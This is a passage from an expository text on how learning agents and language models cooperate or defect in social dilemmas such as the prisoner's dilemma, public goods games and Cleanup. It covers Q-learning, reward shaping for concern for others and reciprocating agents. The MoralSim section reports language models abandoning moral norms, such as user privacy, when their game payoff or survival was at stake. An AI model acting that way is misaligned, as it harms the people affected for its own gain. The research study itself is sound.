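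| Policy | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Pavlov | C | D | D | C |
| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C |

Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, can learn policies like these. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in situation s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Here the situation is the outcome of the last round. After each action, the learner corrects one entry:

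Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

In this formula, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. The maximum is over the actions available in s′. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally explores by trying another.

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked which of the 16 policies are stable when two players take turns learning the best reply to each other. Except at isolated values of the discount factor γ, only three are best replies to themselves. Always defecting is stable at any γ. The grim trigger is stable if γ exceeds the threshold derived earlier, which is one half in the caps game, and Pavlov is stable if γ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P).

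In the caps game, (T − R)/(R − P) equals 1, so Pavlov is never stable. A player who defects once against Pavlov gains T − R. In the next round both players defect, so the first defector loses R − P, and then cooperation resumes. Here the gain and the loss are both 1, but the loss comes later, so an agent that discounts future rewards at all will take the gain.

Tit-for-tat fails for a different reason. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once, they then take turns exploiting each other and average a reward of 1.5 a round. A patient player does better by forgiving the defection and getting back to 2 a round, while an impatient one does better by defecting in the first place.

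Memory makes some reciprocal policies stable, but always defecting is stable too, and learning tends to start near it. A new learner acts roughly at random and doesn't respond to what its partner does, so memory is useless against it and defecting is again the best reply. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) note in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that when two Q-learners choose at random, the only stable value estimates favour defecting in every situation. Once both have learned to defect, a program that cooperates alone gets a reward of 0 instead of 1.

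### Apples and wolves

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners on two sequential social dilemmas. Each learner used deep Q-learning, which replaces Q-learning's table of estimates with a neural network so that an agent can act on an image of its surroundings. The networks were tiny by today's standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units each.

In their first game, Gathering, agents collect apples worth 1 point each and can fire a beam at each other. An agent hit twice is removed from the game for a set time. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

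The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out after being hit, and trained the agents for 40 million steps. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. When apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone, because an agent gains nothing by removing a competitor when there are already more apples than it can collect. When further training changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

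When Leibo and colleagues matched peaceful policies against aggressive ones, most of the social dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas, in which both greed and fear favor aggression. A greedy agent can knock out a peaceful one and have the apples to itself. An agent that fears an aggressive opponent also does better by being aggressive, because the two take turns knocking each other out and each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent would get no time alone with them.

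In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are within that radius. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the radius was wider. Some learned to meet first and then hunt, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. Depending on the settings, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a game of chicken.

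Both games can therefore produce the same kind of payoff table, yet a larger neural network made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples peacefully with almost no attention to the other agent, but hitting a moving rival takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simple and hunting together takes skill. A larger network helps agents learn the harder behaviour, which is defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. The explanation fits the results, though the experiment did not measure difficulty separately.

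More patient agents defected more in both games. In the theory of repeated games, patience helps cooperation because patient players give more weight to future retaliation. In Gathering, patience probably had the opposite effect because the benefit of removing a rival also comes later, when the agent can pick undisturbed.

### How Q-learners can get from defection to Pavlov

Selfish learners can escape mutual defection under some conditions. Bertrand and colleagues proved this for a Q-learner that remembers one round and plays against itself, with both players using and updating the same table of estimates.

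Their numerical example is equivalent to a public goods game for two players with 2 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.8. The payoffs are T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8, and the discount factor is 0.6. Pavlov is stable here because the discount factor exceeds the threshold (T − R)/(R − P) = 0.125. Cooperating forever is worth 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9, compared with 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 for defecting forever.

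Suppose the table starts with the following estimates, which favour defection in both situations.

| Last round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 6 | 6.5 |
| Both cooperated | 7 | 8.5 |

The estimates after one-sided defections also favour defecting. Leaving exploration aside, learning then goes through three phases.

1. Both players begin by defecting. They keep finding themselves in the situation "both defected" and keep defecting, so the only estimate that changes is the 6.5. It drifts down towards 5, the true value of permanent defection. When it falls below 6, cooperating looks better after mutual defection, and both players switch at the same moment. Their policy is now lose-shift.
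2. Both cooperate, then both defect, because 8.5 is still greater than 7, then both cooperate again. Alternating like this is worth 6.5 to a player who is about to defect, so the estimate of 8.5 drifts down towards 6.5. When it falls below 7, the players start to cooperate after mutual cooperation as well. This policy is Pavlov.
3. Both now cooperate in every round. The estimate of 7 rises towards 9, the true value of permanent cooperation, and nothing pushes the players back.

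The starting estimates have to be optimistic, but only within limits. The estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must start between 5 and 6.5. If it is lower, the estimate for defecting always stays above it. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must start between 6.5 and 9. If it is lower, the players go on alternating. If it is higher, they cooperate for a while, until the estimate falls below the one for defecting, and then switch back to defecting.

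The shared table is an even stronger assumption. If only one player switched to cooperation after mutual defection, when the first phase ends, it would get 1.8 against a defector, and its estimate for cooperating would soon fall. Because both players read from the same table, they always switch together and get 3.6.

Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to learners that explore. If the learning rate and the amount of exploration are small enough, the players reach either Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, cooperation disappeared when players took the lower-rated action a fifth of the time. The researchers also trained neural networks against a random opponent, which taught them to defect, and then let them play against themselves. These networks reached Pavlov too. The proof doesn't cover two separate learners, but Bertrand and colleagues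 cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which such pairs moved between several policies and played Pavlov most of the time.

Pavlov is also risky outside self-play. Against a partner that always defects, it cooperates every other round and gets the sucker payoff each time it does.

### Cycles of cooperation without memory

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) found Q-learners without memory that keep cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. According to the algebra at the start of this section, this should never happen. The two economists are interested in pricing algorithms, so they call cooperation collusion.

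Each of their learners has only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. In simulations with a multiplier of 1.8, pairs of learners cooperated most of the time but broke off again and again for short spells of defection. The cycle works like this:

1. While both cooperate, each occasionally explores by defecting and gets the temptation payoff. The estimate for defecting slowly rises until, for one of the players, it overtakes the estimate for cooperating.
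2. That player starts to defect. The other now gets the sucker payoff for cooperating, so its estimate for cooperating drops quickly and it defects too.
3. Both estimates for defecting now fall fast, because the players are defecting in nearly every round and getting only the payoff for mutual defection.
4. The players hardly ever cooperate during this spell, so they hardly ever correct their estimates for cooperating. These still largely reflect the good times. Once the estimates for defecting fall below them, both players go back to cooperating at nearly the same time, and the cycle restarts.

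The algebra compares the rewards for cooperating and defecting against the same partner behaviour. These learners compare an estimate of the reward for cooperating, formed when the partner cooperated, with an estimate of the reward for defecting, formed when the partner defected. They cooperate because of this mistake. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a learner learns to play the dominant strategy, which is to defect, if after every round it works out what the other action would have earned against the partner's actual move and corrects both estimates at the same rate.

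More exploration also reduces the mistake. For learners that start with identical estimates, and in the limit of very small and frequent updates, the cooperative outcome exists only if the share of rounds with a random choice is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g),

where g is the multiplier. With g = 1.8 the limit is two-thirds, far above the exploration rates that researchers normally use. The caps game corresponds to g = 4/3, which gives a limit of about 0.29. Even below the limit, some starting estimates lead to permanent defection instead.

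Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, found that after a bad start, learners can stay stuck in long phases of mutual defection, which he calls Q-traps. To escape, both players have to try cooperating at about the same time. If each chooses randomly in 10% of rounds, each cooperates in only 5% of rounds, and the other player defects in 19 out of 20 of those. Escape is even harder when random shocks affect each player's payoffs separately. Compte also found that a player can have a selfish reason to bias its program slightly towards cooperation, because doing so makes the traps rarer and shorter.

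### Do Q-learners cooperate when people do?

People also learn from experience in repeated games, so comparing these simulations with people's choices can help show whether the results apply beyond one algorithm. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023) simulated pairs of Q-learners with one round of memory under 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors and learning settings, with 100 games of a million rounds for each combination. It then compared the results with people's first choices in their seventh repeated game, using 24 experimental conditions from data that Dal Bó and Fréchette had pooled.

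Q-learners cooperated more in the conditions where people cooperated more, with a correlation above 0.8. The main influences on cooperation were also similar. Dal Bó and Fréchette's best predictor was how unsure of the partner a player can be and still do best by cooperating. Schaefer's measure also includes how strongly the payoffs pull players towards cooperation or defection. The two measures gave different predictions for only one of the 24 conditions. Fewer than half of the people cooperated in that condition, as Schaefer's measure predicted, but one case is too few to show which measure is better.

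The correlation supports the conclusion that the same payoffs and prospects of future play favour cooperation in both people and machines, but it does not mean that people learn by Q-learning. The human figure is the share of people who cooperated in an opening round, whereas the machine figure is the share of pairs whose final policies recover from mutual defection and don't let one player keep exploiting the other. Schaefer matched each human condition to the 100 most similar simulations by two summary measures, not by identical payoffs, and he had to assume that exploration plays no role for people. The machines also had a million rounds to learn, compared with six games for people.

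### Language models and the memory curse

Language models come to these games with a great deal of knowledge from human writing, and most have never trained on the payoffs. Their post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can still change how they play. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *COOPSHIFT*, compared seven families of open models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to today's much larger systems. From each family they took three released versions:

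- the base model, which has only learned to predict text,
- a version after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers,
- a later version that developers had trained further on preferences or rewards.

Copies of the same model played each other in seven games for 200 rounds. The prompt told them to aim for a high long-run score and gave a 99% chance of another round. The models could see the last two rounds in one condition and the last forty in the other. The longer history changed cooperation in the six games with two choices as follows.

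| Training stage | Average change in cooperation, in percentage points | Families in which cooperation fell |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.2 | 2 of 7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −8.1 | 7 of 7 |
| After preference or reward training | −10.9 | 7 of 7 |

Liu and colleagues use the term "memory curse" for a fall in cooperation when models can see a longer history. They suggest that the fall may reinforce itself. A model that cooperates less after a defection adds another defection to the history its partner sees, and if neither readily forgives, cooperation keeps falling. This resembles the decline among the Zurich students, who gave a little less than they saw others give.

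Post-trained models also cooperated less overall. These are average cooperation rates with forty visible rounds.

| Game | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Commons | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Prisoner's dilemma for three players | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is enough | 76% | 47% | 40% |
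| Assurance, a stag hunt for three players | 87% | 76% | 78% |

In one-shot public goods games, models with preference or reward training contributed about 9 percentage points more than the fine-tuned versions. This advantage disappeared in repeated play, which a test with a single decision would have missed.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of history in a controlled experiment, keeping each model and the payoffs the same while changing how many rounds the model could see. The comparison between training stages is weaker evidence about cause, because each developer used different examples, amounts of training and methods, and a released version combines all of these. Post-training, as these seven developers did it, usually came with a stronger memory curse, but the results don't show which part of it was responsible. To find out, researchers would have to train several copies of one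 base model, varying only one part of the post-training.

Seven families are also a small sample. The extra decline after fine-tuning averages 6.9 points, but its 95% interval barely excludes zero. The further 2.8 points after preference or reward training could be due to chance. In one family, InternLM2, the base model instead loses more cooperation than either later version.

Self-play further complicates the comparison because changing the model also changes its partner's behaviour. To address this, Liu and colleagues ran a separate test in which models made a single decision with or without seeing the saved record of a public goods game. When the game might continue, showing the record cut contributions by 16 points in fine-tuned models and by 22 in models with preference or reward training. When models were told that this was the last round, the cuts were 16 and 12 points, respectively.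 So seeing past behaviour lowers contributions even without a live partner, but the test left out the base models and can't confirm the largest contrast.

The base models may not be a good benchmark for cooperation. The smallest, SmolLM2, cooperated in more than 99% of its decisions in the public goods, commons and prisoner's dilemma games at every payoff setting. A model that gives the same answer whatever the payoffs is probably not taking them into account, and its choices can't vary much with what happened in earlier rounds either. Post-trained models may therefore look less cooperative partly because they have begun to respond to the game. Consistent with this, their cooperation fell more steeply than the base models' as the payoffs became less favorable to cooperating.

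These models were not trained on points from the games, unlike the language models in some experiments on reciprocity, which drifted towards greed under ordinary reinforcement learning. Not every stage of post-training reduces cooperation. Liu and colleagues followed one family of models, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages. A late round of reinforcement learning for following instructions raised cooperation in one-shot games and with both lengths of history, though a longer history still reduced the model's cooperation more than the base version's.

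## Can a machine be trained to value the outcomes of others?

An independent learner defects because its reward leaves out what defection does to its partner. A designer can include that effect by training each agent on its own payoff plus w times its partner's payoff. The agent is selfish when w = 0 and weights both payoffs equally when w = 1.

To find how large w must be in the caps game, suppose first that Bill gives up his cap. Rose's total is then

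- 2 + 2w if she gives up hers, and
- 3 + 0w = 3 if she keeps it.

Giving is better when 2 + 2w > 3, so w must exceed one half. If Bill keeps his cap, her total is

- 0 + 3w if she gives up hers, and
- 1 + w if she keeps it.

Giving is better when 3w > 1 + w, which again means w must exceed one half. Above that weight, cooperation is a dominant strategy. The two thresholds are the same because handing over a cap always loses the giver 1 point and gains the other player 2. Nowak's condition for kin selection has the same form, with relatedness in place of w.

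An agent that puts weight w on its partner's outcomes will give up a point whenever doing so brings the partner more than 1/w points. At w = 0.6, it will hand over a cap that the partner values twice as much as it does, but it won't give the partner a dollar of its own unless w is above 1.

Psychologists have long measured this weight in people, and they call it social value orientation. Suppose someone can have $100 while a stranger gets $10, or $85 while the stranger also gets $85. Choosing the second option implies a weight above one fifth. Researchers usually express the weight as an angle whose tangent is w, so a pure individualist is at 0° and someone who values both payoffs equally is at 45°. Competitive people, who would give up some of their own payoff to lower the other person's, have negative angles. The threshold in the caps game is about 27°. In surveys of adults, up to 60% score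 as prosocial, 30% to 40% as individualists and 5% to 10% as competitive.

*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) gives learning agents this kind of orientation as a target for how rewards are divided. The angle here represents the ratio between the rewards that an agent and the rest of its group have actually received, and an extra term in the agent's reward depends on how far that angle is from its target. A target of 45° is met equally well when everybody earns 1 and when everybody earns 2, so only the ordinary game reward gives agents a reason to prefer 2. Agents in a group can have different targets, and *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) cites evidence that mixed populations can cooperate more.

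### How much concern is enough

The threshold of one half applies to the caps game, and other dilemmas need more or less concern for others. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, measure this by the largest share of its own reward each player can keep, with the rest split equally among the others, while cooperation is still dominant. They study actual transfers, but the incentives are the same as for an agent that puts weight on other players' payoffs. In the caps game each player can keep up to two thirds. The third given away is half the share kept, which corresponds to w = 1/2.

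The share falls steeply in larger groups. With a multiplier of 1.6, players in the public goods game can keep 40% of their rewards in a group of four, but only 4% in a group of forty. The weight they must give each other player's rewards, relative to their own, rises much less, from 0.5 to 0.62. The share falls mainly because each player has 39 others to consider instead of three.

The share each player can keep also depends on who affects whom. Willis and colleagues describe a game for three players in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the others 3 points in total. If the other two split the benefit, each player can keep at most three fifths. If all of it goes to the next player in a circle, each can keep three quarters, as long as the neighbour it can help is the only other player whose outcome it values.

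Games that unfold over many steps have no payoff table to solve, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimated the share by training agents in two games. In both, seven agents each earn 1 point for every apple they collect. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when more are left in a patch, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In Clean Up, apples grow only while the river is fairly clean, and agents earn nothing for cleaning it.

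The agents first trained selfishly, with more players joining in stages. Groups of up to four did well in Commons Harvest, but groups of five or more soon ran out of apples. The researchers then gradually increased how much each agent valued the others' rewards, until the group's total reward was statistically no worse than the best they had measured. The table compares these results with those from the simpler games, with the shares converted into weights.

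| Game | Largest share of its own reward an agent can keep | Weight needed on each other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Caps game | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Public goods, 4 players | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Public goods, 40 players | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Commons Harvest, 7 agents | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Clean Up, 7 agents | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.50 |

In Commons Harvest the average total rose abruptly, from 295 when agents kept a third of their rewards to 540 when they kept 29%. These estimates are rough because they rest on five training runs per setting. In one recorded run of Clean Up, an agent became a full-time cleaner that picked no apples, and its only reward was its share of what the other agents earned.

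More concern for others was not always better. When Willis and colleagues trained new groups to check the estimates, agents at the threshold did slightly better than agents rewarded with the plain group total. The researchers suggest that when all agents get the same reward, each has trouble learning which part its own actions earned, and some stop contributing. In a third game, about picking mushrooms, concern for others did not help. The mushrooms that benefited everybody were the best choice even for a selfish agent, because eating them made more of them grow. Agents trained in the full group from the start had looked selfish only because they failed to learn this.

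### Guilt and envy

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different motive in 1999, called inequity aversion. In their model, people dislike unequal outcomes, and how much they dislike them depends on who is ahead. Player i, with payoff r_i in a group of N, has the utility

U_i = r_i − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where both sums run over the other players. The α term is a penalty for being behind, which researchers often call envy. The β term is a penalty for being ahead, or guilt. As with greed and fear, these names refer only to terms in a formula.

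In the caps game, Rose's utilities become:

| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates** | 2 | −3α |
| **Rose defects** | 3 − 3β | 1 |

If Bill cooperates, Rose does better by cooperating when 2 > 3 − 3β, that is, when β exceeds one third. If Bill defects, she gets 1 by defecting and at most 0 by cooperating, so defecting is her best reply however large β is.

With β above one third, the game is therefore a stag hunt. Guilt removes the greed motive and leaves the fear, whereas a weight of more than one half on the partner's payoff removes both. Two guilty players will cooperate if they trust each other enough. Rose should cooperate if she thinks the probability that Bill will do so is above

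(1 + 3α)/(3α + 3β).

With β = 0.6 and no envy (α = 0), a player prefers to cooperate only if the other player is at least 56% likely to cooperate. With α = 0.6 as well, that threshold rises to 78%, because envy makes being exploited worse.

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) added both penalties to reinforcement learning. Five agents at a time played Cleanup and Harvest, which closely resemble the two apple games above. Each agent could also fine another with a beam that took 1 point from the user and 50 from the target.

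Agents collect apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single instant would mean little. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals in which older rewards counted for less, and let every agent see everyone's total. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. These values can't be compared with the one-third threshold, because an agent that stays ahead incurs the guilt penalty again at every step.

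Selfish agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents did far better, and two of the five regularly cleaned. Envy did not help, since fining a free rider does not teach it to clean. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five could keep the apples from running out by fining those who took too many. However, the fines destroyed much of what the group had gained. Punishment similarly reduced the earnings of Fehr and Gächter's students in their early rounds.

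Timing mattered a good deal. An agent that strips a patch gets its apples immediately, but the damage appears much later and is hard to connect with its cause. Guilt and envy penalise the imbalance straight away. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup, its benefit disappeared, and envy in Harvest worked only when it coincided with the overharvesting. So guilt and envy succeeded partly by making the consequences easier to learn, which would help even agents with no conflict of interest.

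### Letting motivations evolve

Hughes and colleagues chose the form of the motives and searched for good values of α and β. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used a process modelled on natural selection to determine both the form and the values. They gave each agent a tiny neural network that used the recent rewards of all five players to produce an extra reward. Within a game, agents learned from the apples plus this extra reward. Over a much longer period, the program copied the networks that had done well, with slight changes.

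The researchers compared several ways of arranging the selection, again in Cleanup and Harvest.

| Source of the extra reward | Who plays together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random groups | Almost nothing in Cleanup; in Harvest, what agents get by picking as fast as they can |
| None | Cooperators with cooperators | No better |
| Each agent's own network | Random groups | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
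| Each agent's own network | Cooperators with cooperators | Very good in both |
| One network for the whole group | Random groups | Equally good in both |

With separate networks and random groups, selection favoured selfish motives. In Cleanup, an agent that let others clean the river collected more apples than they did, so the program was more likely to copy it. Grouping cooperators together removed this advantage, but the program needed an accurate record of how cooperative each agent had been. In Cleanup, it counted how often an agent had cleaned in the previous game.

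The last arrangement needed no such record. All five players in a game received the same reward network, and the program scored the network by the group's total reward but each agent's behaviour by that agent's own reward. A shared network can't score well by exploiting the other players, because they all have it too. The results matched those of the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues had designed by hand.

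The evolved motives differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents needed only to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the network combined two terms of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues think discouraged overharvesting. One kind of concern for others might therefore not suit every environment. In these experiments, as in the 2018 ones, agents saw one another's rewards perfectly, which they rarely would outside a simulation.

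### Moral rewards for language models

A language model already has some grasp of fairness from its training text, so a designer can reward it for acting on a norm. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) tried two such rewards on Gemma2-2b, a small open model, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward was the sum of both players' payoffs, equivalent to setting w = 1. The other penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round.

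The two rewards differ when the partner defects. In the caps game, cooperating always raises the total by 1, so the welfare reward favours it even against a partner that never cooperates. The norm does not penalise defecting against a defector, so it permits retaliation. Tennant and colleagues also used moral rewards to make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned in earlier training. Some of the moral strategies carried over to other two-player games with different payoffs.

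*MoralReason* (2025) tested a similar idea on written dilemmas that the model had not seen in training. Reinforcement learning shifted the model's choices towards utilitarian or duty-based answers, depending on the reward. Training it towards virtue ethics did not work, apparently because the model already tended to choose virtue-based answers.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used worked examples in place of rewards. Their moral agent follows a model from economics called *homo moralis*, which maximises

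(1 − κ) × (own expected payoff) + κ × (own payoff if the partner followed the same strategy).

The second part is a version of Kant's question about what would happen if everybody acted this way, and it does not include the partner's payoff. In the caps game, defecting adds 1 to the first payoff and subtracts 1 from the second, so the agent cooperates when κ is above one half.

Lu and colleagues set κ to one half and worked out the best choices in 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on these solutions, with the reasoning written out, and trained a selfish version the same way on another 400 games. Then they tested both versions on six prisoner's dilemmas and on two kinds of game that were not in the training, the trust game and the ultimatum game. In the trust game, a player who receives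 an investment can return part of it or keep everything. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with very little.

| Choice as second player | People | Original GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
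| Accepts an unequal split in the ultimatum game | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The moral version was no more cooperative than the original, but it responded better to the payoffs. In one prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10. Because T + S is greater than 2R, two players who take turns exploiting each other earn more than two steady cooperators, and Kant's question no longer favours cooperation. The moral version repaid cooperation only 32% of the time in this game, compared with 90% for the original.

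The training only partly carried over to the new games. The moral version returned money in the trust game, as the original already did. In the ultimatum game, an agent with *homo moralis* preferences should accept any offer. A selfish agent should too, because 15 points are better than the 10 that follow a refusal. But when the split was 85 to 15, the moral version accepted 2% of the time and the selfish version never did. Both seem to have learned habits from the training game along with the intended preferences.

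Lu and colleagues also tried prompting GPT-4o to be self-interested or moral. It cooperated often either way, and did not adjust to the payoffs as a self-interested or moral agent would. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples changed behaviour more than prompting did, though it did not produce exactly the preferences in the formula.

### Norms that cost something

A model may choose the moral answer in a written dilemma but abandon it when acting on it would lower its own payoff. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, using a set of simulations called MoralSim. Nine language models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, each framed as a moral story. In one story, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, rival companies decide whether to train their AI on data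 that violates users' privacy. In a third, rival companies choose between a clean and a polluting way to make a household cleaner.

The models were given no explicit goal. Each faced one opponent that always cooperated and one that always defected, and in some runs the game ended early if the model's payoff fell too low. The score was the share of rounds in which the model cooperated or, in the public goods game, the average share of its money that it contributed.

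| Model | Cooperation, neutral story | Cooperation, moral story | Survival, neutral story | Survival, moral story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% | 86% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% | 100% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% | 100% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% | 97% | 99% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |

The survival columns give the share of risky rounds in which the model's payoff stayed above the limit. Every model, including the four not shown, cooperated more when the story was moral, so the norms had some effect, but no model always followed them. All cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and less when their survival was at stake. They mostly behaved best towards the business partner and worst in the privacy story, where the victims are users who take no part in the game. Backmann and colleagues suggest that this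 is because the players are partners in the business story and competitors in the privacy story.

Half of the fixed opponents always defected, so a model playing tit-for-tat would score only a little over 50%. A middling score can therefore mean either a weak commitment to the norm or a firm policy of retaliation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems closer to the second, since its moves matched its opponent's previous move about three quarters of the time, more often than any other model's. Newer models have since replaced these, which date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems.

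### Who would choose such an agent?

The main objection to building in concern for others is that unconditional concern makes a policy exploitable, meaning that a selfish partner can repeatedly gain at its expense. MoralSim's survival figures illustrate this, since the models that cooperated most were also the least likely to survive. In the caps game, an agent with w above one half gives up its cap in every round, so a selfish partner gets 3 points each time and the agent gets 0. Researchers have also measured this kind of loss in agents trained on summed rewards.

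Guilt offers more protection in theory, because a guilty agent's best reply to a defector is still to defect. The learning agents of 2018 benefited little from this. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", since cooperation in Cleanup required nearly every agent in the group to be guilty.

Suppose Bill and Rose each choose an agent to play for them, either a selfish one or one with w above one half. A caring agent always gives up its cap and a selfish one always keeps it, so Bill and Rose are again playing the caps game, and choosing the selfish agent is the dominant strategy. Making the machines care about others solves the dilemma between them but moves it to their owners. Willis and colleagues similarly argue in their 2023 paper that self-interested parties may have no reason to adopt such motives, and they propose binding payments between players instead.

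Lu and colleagues describe surveys suggesting that people do reason like this about machines. Respondents approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred for themselves a car that protected its passengers.

A developer whose model acts for both Bill and Rose has a different choice. If it gives them both selfish agents, they earn 1 each, and if it gives them both caring ones, they earn 2 each. A regulator that sets a standard for all developers has the same choice. The experiments by Wang and colleagues are similar on a small scale, since motives evolved to be selfish when each agent had its own and cooperative when the whole group shared them.

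Caring agents can benefit even if some agents remain selfish. If a share q of all agents are caring and they meet at random, a caring agent earns 2q on average and a selfish one earns 1 + 2q. Once q is above one half, even the caring agents do better than they would if every agent were selfish. At q = 0.8, caring agents earn 1.6 and selfish agents earn 2.6. But at any q, an owner gains one point by switching from a caring agent to a selfish one.

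A common standard therefore has to work even though the owners it covers always have a reason to evade it. They could turn to a developer outside the regulator's reach or retrain the model they have, and retraining can be cheap. The method that produced the moral version of GPT-4o also produced, from a different set of 400 examples, a version that never repaid cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

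## Can self-interested machines learn to reciprocate?

Anyone who sends a caring machine into the caps game would earn one more point by sending a selfish one. A selfish machine that reciprocates might avoid this problem, because it cooperates only while doing so is in its interest. Tit-for-tat and the grim trigger work this way, but machines trained to maximize their own reward rarely discover such rules, because early in training their partners don't respond to what they do. Researchers have got around this either by building reciprocity into the machine or by changing how it learns.

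### Reciprocity by design

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, which is impossible in a game where no single move counts as cooperation or defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built a version for such games. Before it meets any partner, their agent learns two policies by self-play: a cooperative one, trained on the sum of both players' rewards, and a selfish one, trained on its own reward. It starts with the cooperative policy and then follows a fixed procedure:

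1. At each step, it compares the partner's move with the move that the cooperative policy would have made in the partner's place.
2. If they differ, it simulates how the game would continue after each move. The extra reward that the partner gets from its actual move is a debit.
3. When the debits add up to more than a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for k turns. It chooses k so that the partner loses more during those turns than it gained.
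4. It then clears the account and cooperates again.

In the caps game, the agent has to punish a defection for at least two turns, because a single turn would only cancel what the partner gained by defecting. Pavlov is not stable in this game for the same reason. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that even a partner who knows exactly how the agent works can do no better than cooperate, as long as lasting cooperation is sufficiently more valuable than lasting defection. With the caps payoffs, their condition requires a discount factor above one half, the same threshold as for the grim trigger.

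They tested the agent in a game called Coins. Two players move around a small board and get 1 point for any coin they pick up, but a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of that player's colour. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | Score against a copy of itself | Loss from facing a selfish partner, relative to playing selfishly too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of playing selfishly |
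|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Reciprocating agent | 63 | 16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only the reciprocating agent made cooperation the better choice for its partner. It still lost 16 points to a selfish partner, because it returns to cooperation after every punishment and a persistent defector can cheat it again. The grim trigger did no better than plain selfishness, even against a copy of itself. It defected permanently as soon as the partner made any move that its own cooperative policy would not have made, even if the partner was just taking a different, harmless route to a coin. Measuring defection by what the partner gains avoids punishing such harmless moves.

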